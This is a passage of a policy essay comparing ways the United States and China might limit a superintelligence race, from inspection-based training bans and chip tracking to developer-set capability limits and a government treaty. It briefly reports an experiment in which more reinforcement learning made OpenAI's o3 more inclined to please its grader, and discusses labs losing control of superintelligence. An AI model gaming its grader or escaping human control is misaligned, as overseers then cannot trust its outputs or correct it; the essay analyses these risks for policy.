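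An agreement also needs a planned response to cheating. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of a renewed race and a war may be enough to deter it. In a 2023 *TIME* article that they quote, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted countries to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman's view is reasonable if inspectors catch cheating within weeks, but a country that had raced in secret for a year would start the renewed race a year ahead.

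### Why arms control is rare

States seldom agree to end arms races, even though they are expensive. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, calculated that the $2.7 trillion the world's armed forces spent in 2016 could have ended world poverty, with money left over for health and research.

They blame inspections for the lack of agreements. An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns which weapons it does hold and how well the army guards them. An enemy could use that knowledge in a war. A state may prefer to pay for the arms race if any inspection thorough enough to confirm compliance would also reveal too much.

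Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, think agreements are easiest when inspectors can readily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology hasn't spread throughout the armed forces and the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. The same model can plan a delivery route or an air raid, and a treaty covering every model would send inspectors into every ministry and bank.

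Katzke and Futerman think a ban limited to superintelligence would pass both tests. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, and no economy depends on a system that doesn't exist yet. States could keep their training centres away from their military computers, so inspectors would never have to go near the military ones. A treaty would also be so valuable that governments should be willing to risk exposing some secrets.

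This is too optimistic about the first test. Companies can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and the companies most able to build superintelligence already sell AI to millions of people. Many people therefore depend on the data centres that could produce superintelligence, even though nobody depends on superintelligence itself. Inspectors would have to examine commercial work closely enough to spot a forbidden training run, and companies would worry about their trade secrets.

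### If training becomes cheaper or more dispersed

Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that better methods, or training spread over many sites, could make such a ban harder to check. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms are likely to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

For example, suppose building superintelligence takes a million chips today and a treaty bans any training run on more than 100,000. If better methods halve the number needed every year, a run within the limit could produce superintelligence after about three years and four months. Lowering the limit to 10,000 chips would add about another three years and four months, but inspectors would have to visit many more data centres.

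Dispersed training could cause trouble for inspectors sooner. A million chips could be split among twenty sites of 50,000, and each site might look like an ordinary commercial data centre. Inspectors would then do better to track chips from the factory than to search for suspicious buildings. Tracking is more practical while Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and would become harder if China made more of its own.

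A treaty banning large training runs would probably keep countries safe for years, but not permanently. Those years would be useful if researchers spent them on alignment. A government that signed the treaty and then neglected that research would later face the same choice about whether to race, with more countries able to build superintelligence.

### Strategies that ask little of China

The United States could also prepare for whatever China does. Under Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, it would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter the military abilities its rivals gain from AI. The strategy is inspired by the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

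This strategy is attractive because it requires no promise from China. But it works only if any Chinese advance is small enough for American defences to handle and China keeps control of its own AI. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a superintelligence, well-protected American data centres would offer little safety. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer threats of sabotage, which address that danger more directly, but only if China believes the threats and gives in to them.

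Under RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, the United States would prepare now so that it could change course later (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*). It would fund safety research, monitor the most advanced AI at home and abroad, develop technology for verifying compliance with agreements, and write emergency plans, without yet committing to a race or a ban.

The best policy would then depend on five things that nobody knows:

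- how close AI is to being too dangerous to continue
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist
- whether countries can cooperate on restraint
- whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage
- whether one country can suppress another's AI programme

A moratorium would need China's cooperation, and American dominance would work only if China could be beaten. The strategy itself doesn't depend on China at first. Its weakness is that some options expire. An agreement is easier to reach before either side has started a crash programme, and a government that waits for certainty may wait too long. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks present American policy mostly resembles another of RAND's options, acceleration. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

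Sharing safety research requires even less of China, because it has its own reasons to use a method that keeps its AI under control. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so a state that solved part of the alignment problem should share the solution. As a first step, they propose bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

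The earlier sums show how much shared research could be worth. Suppose that China has a 20 per cent chance of building superintelligence if the United States holds back, and that extinction is nine times as bad as defeat. If shared research cut China's chance of losing control from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, it would reduce the expected harm from American restraint by almost half. The research might also help China to build superintelligence, since many alignment methods make AI more useful. Sharing would still be worthwhile unless it raised China's chance of building superintelligence from 20 per cent to more than about 38 per cent.

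### Limits that developers set together

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on their own limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

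Their suggested measure, *perplexity*, comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, before reinforcement learning. A model with a perplexity of ten is roughly as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score means better prediction. Developers might agree, for example, not to go below five until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

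Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in this one. The measure misses abilities that come from reinforcement learning, developers could easily game it, and it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. The third drawback is especially worrying because, in the experiment with OpenAI's o3, more reinforcement learning made the model more inclined to please its grader. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore slow the growth of raw ability while making models less aligned.

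Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three other measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outside evaluators working inside the company would check the figures. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants legislation to include a speed limit that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Evaluators with good access could make these measures harder to game than perplexity, but somebody would still have to decide which readings should stop a project.

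The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, described OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair if each company judges its own safeguards and raises its own limit. But a rising limit can still hold a company back for a year if an independent body decides when it may rise.

American developers could adopt common limits without China, but probably couldn't keep them for long. Their lead is only months on most measures, so if a limit stopped their progress for a year and Chinese companies ignored it, the Chinese companies could catch up and then pass them. The limits could outlast the American lead only if Chinese developers accepted them too, or the Chinese government imposed them.

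### An agreement between governments

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's recommendation from July 2026, would require the most from China. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments reach a deal in 2029, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which they put their computing power at risk instead of their cities.

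China would have to publish its AI research, let other countries check what its laboratories were doing, and accept the risk of losing its data centres. The United States would have to do the same and give up its lead. The forecasters think this lead is worth little, because they expect the winner of a race to be only slightly ahead and unwilling to slow down alone.

Publishing everything would make secret work easier to notice. If a leading researcher stopped publishing, for example, other countries could ask why. But it would also give any cheat the world's best methods. If those methods halved the number of chips needed each year, a secret project in 2040 would need only about one two-thousandth as many as in 2029. Plan A partly allows for this by letting the companies inside the agreement advance slowly together, so that a cheat with a few thousand chips would face rivals with far better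 systems. Even so, both governments would have to keep the deal for 11 years while cheating required fewer and fewer chips, and the deal would have to survive at least two American presidential elections.
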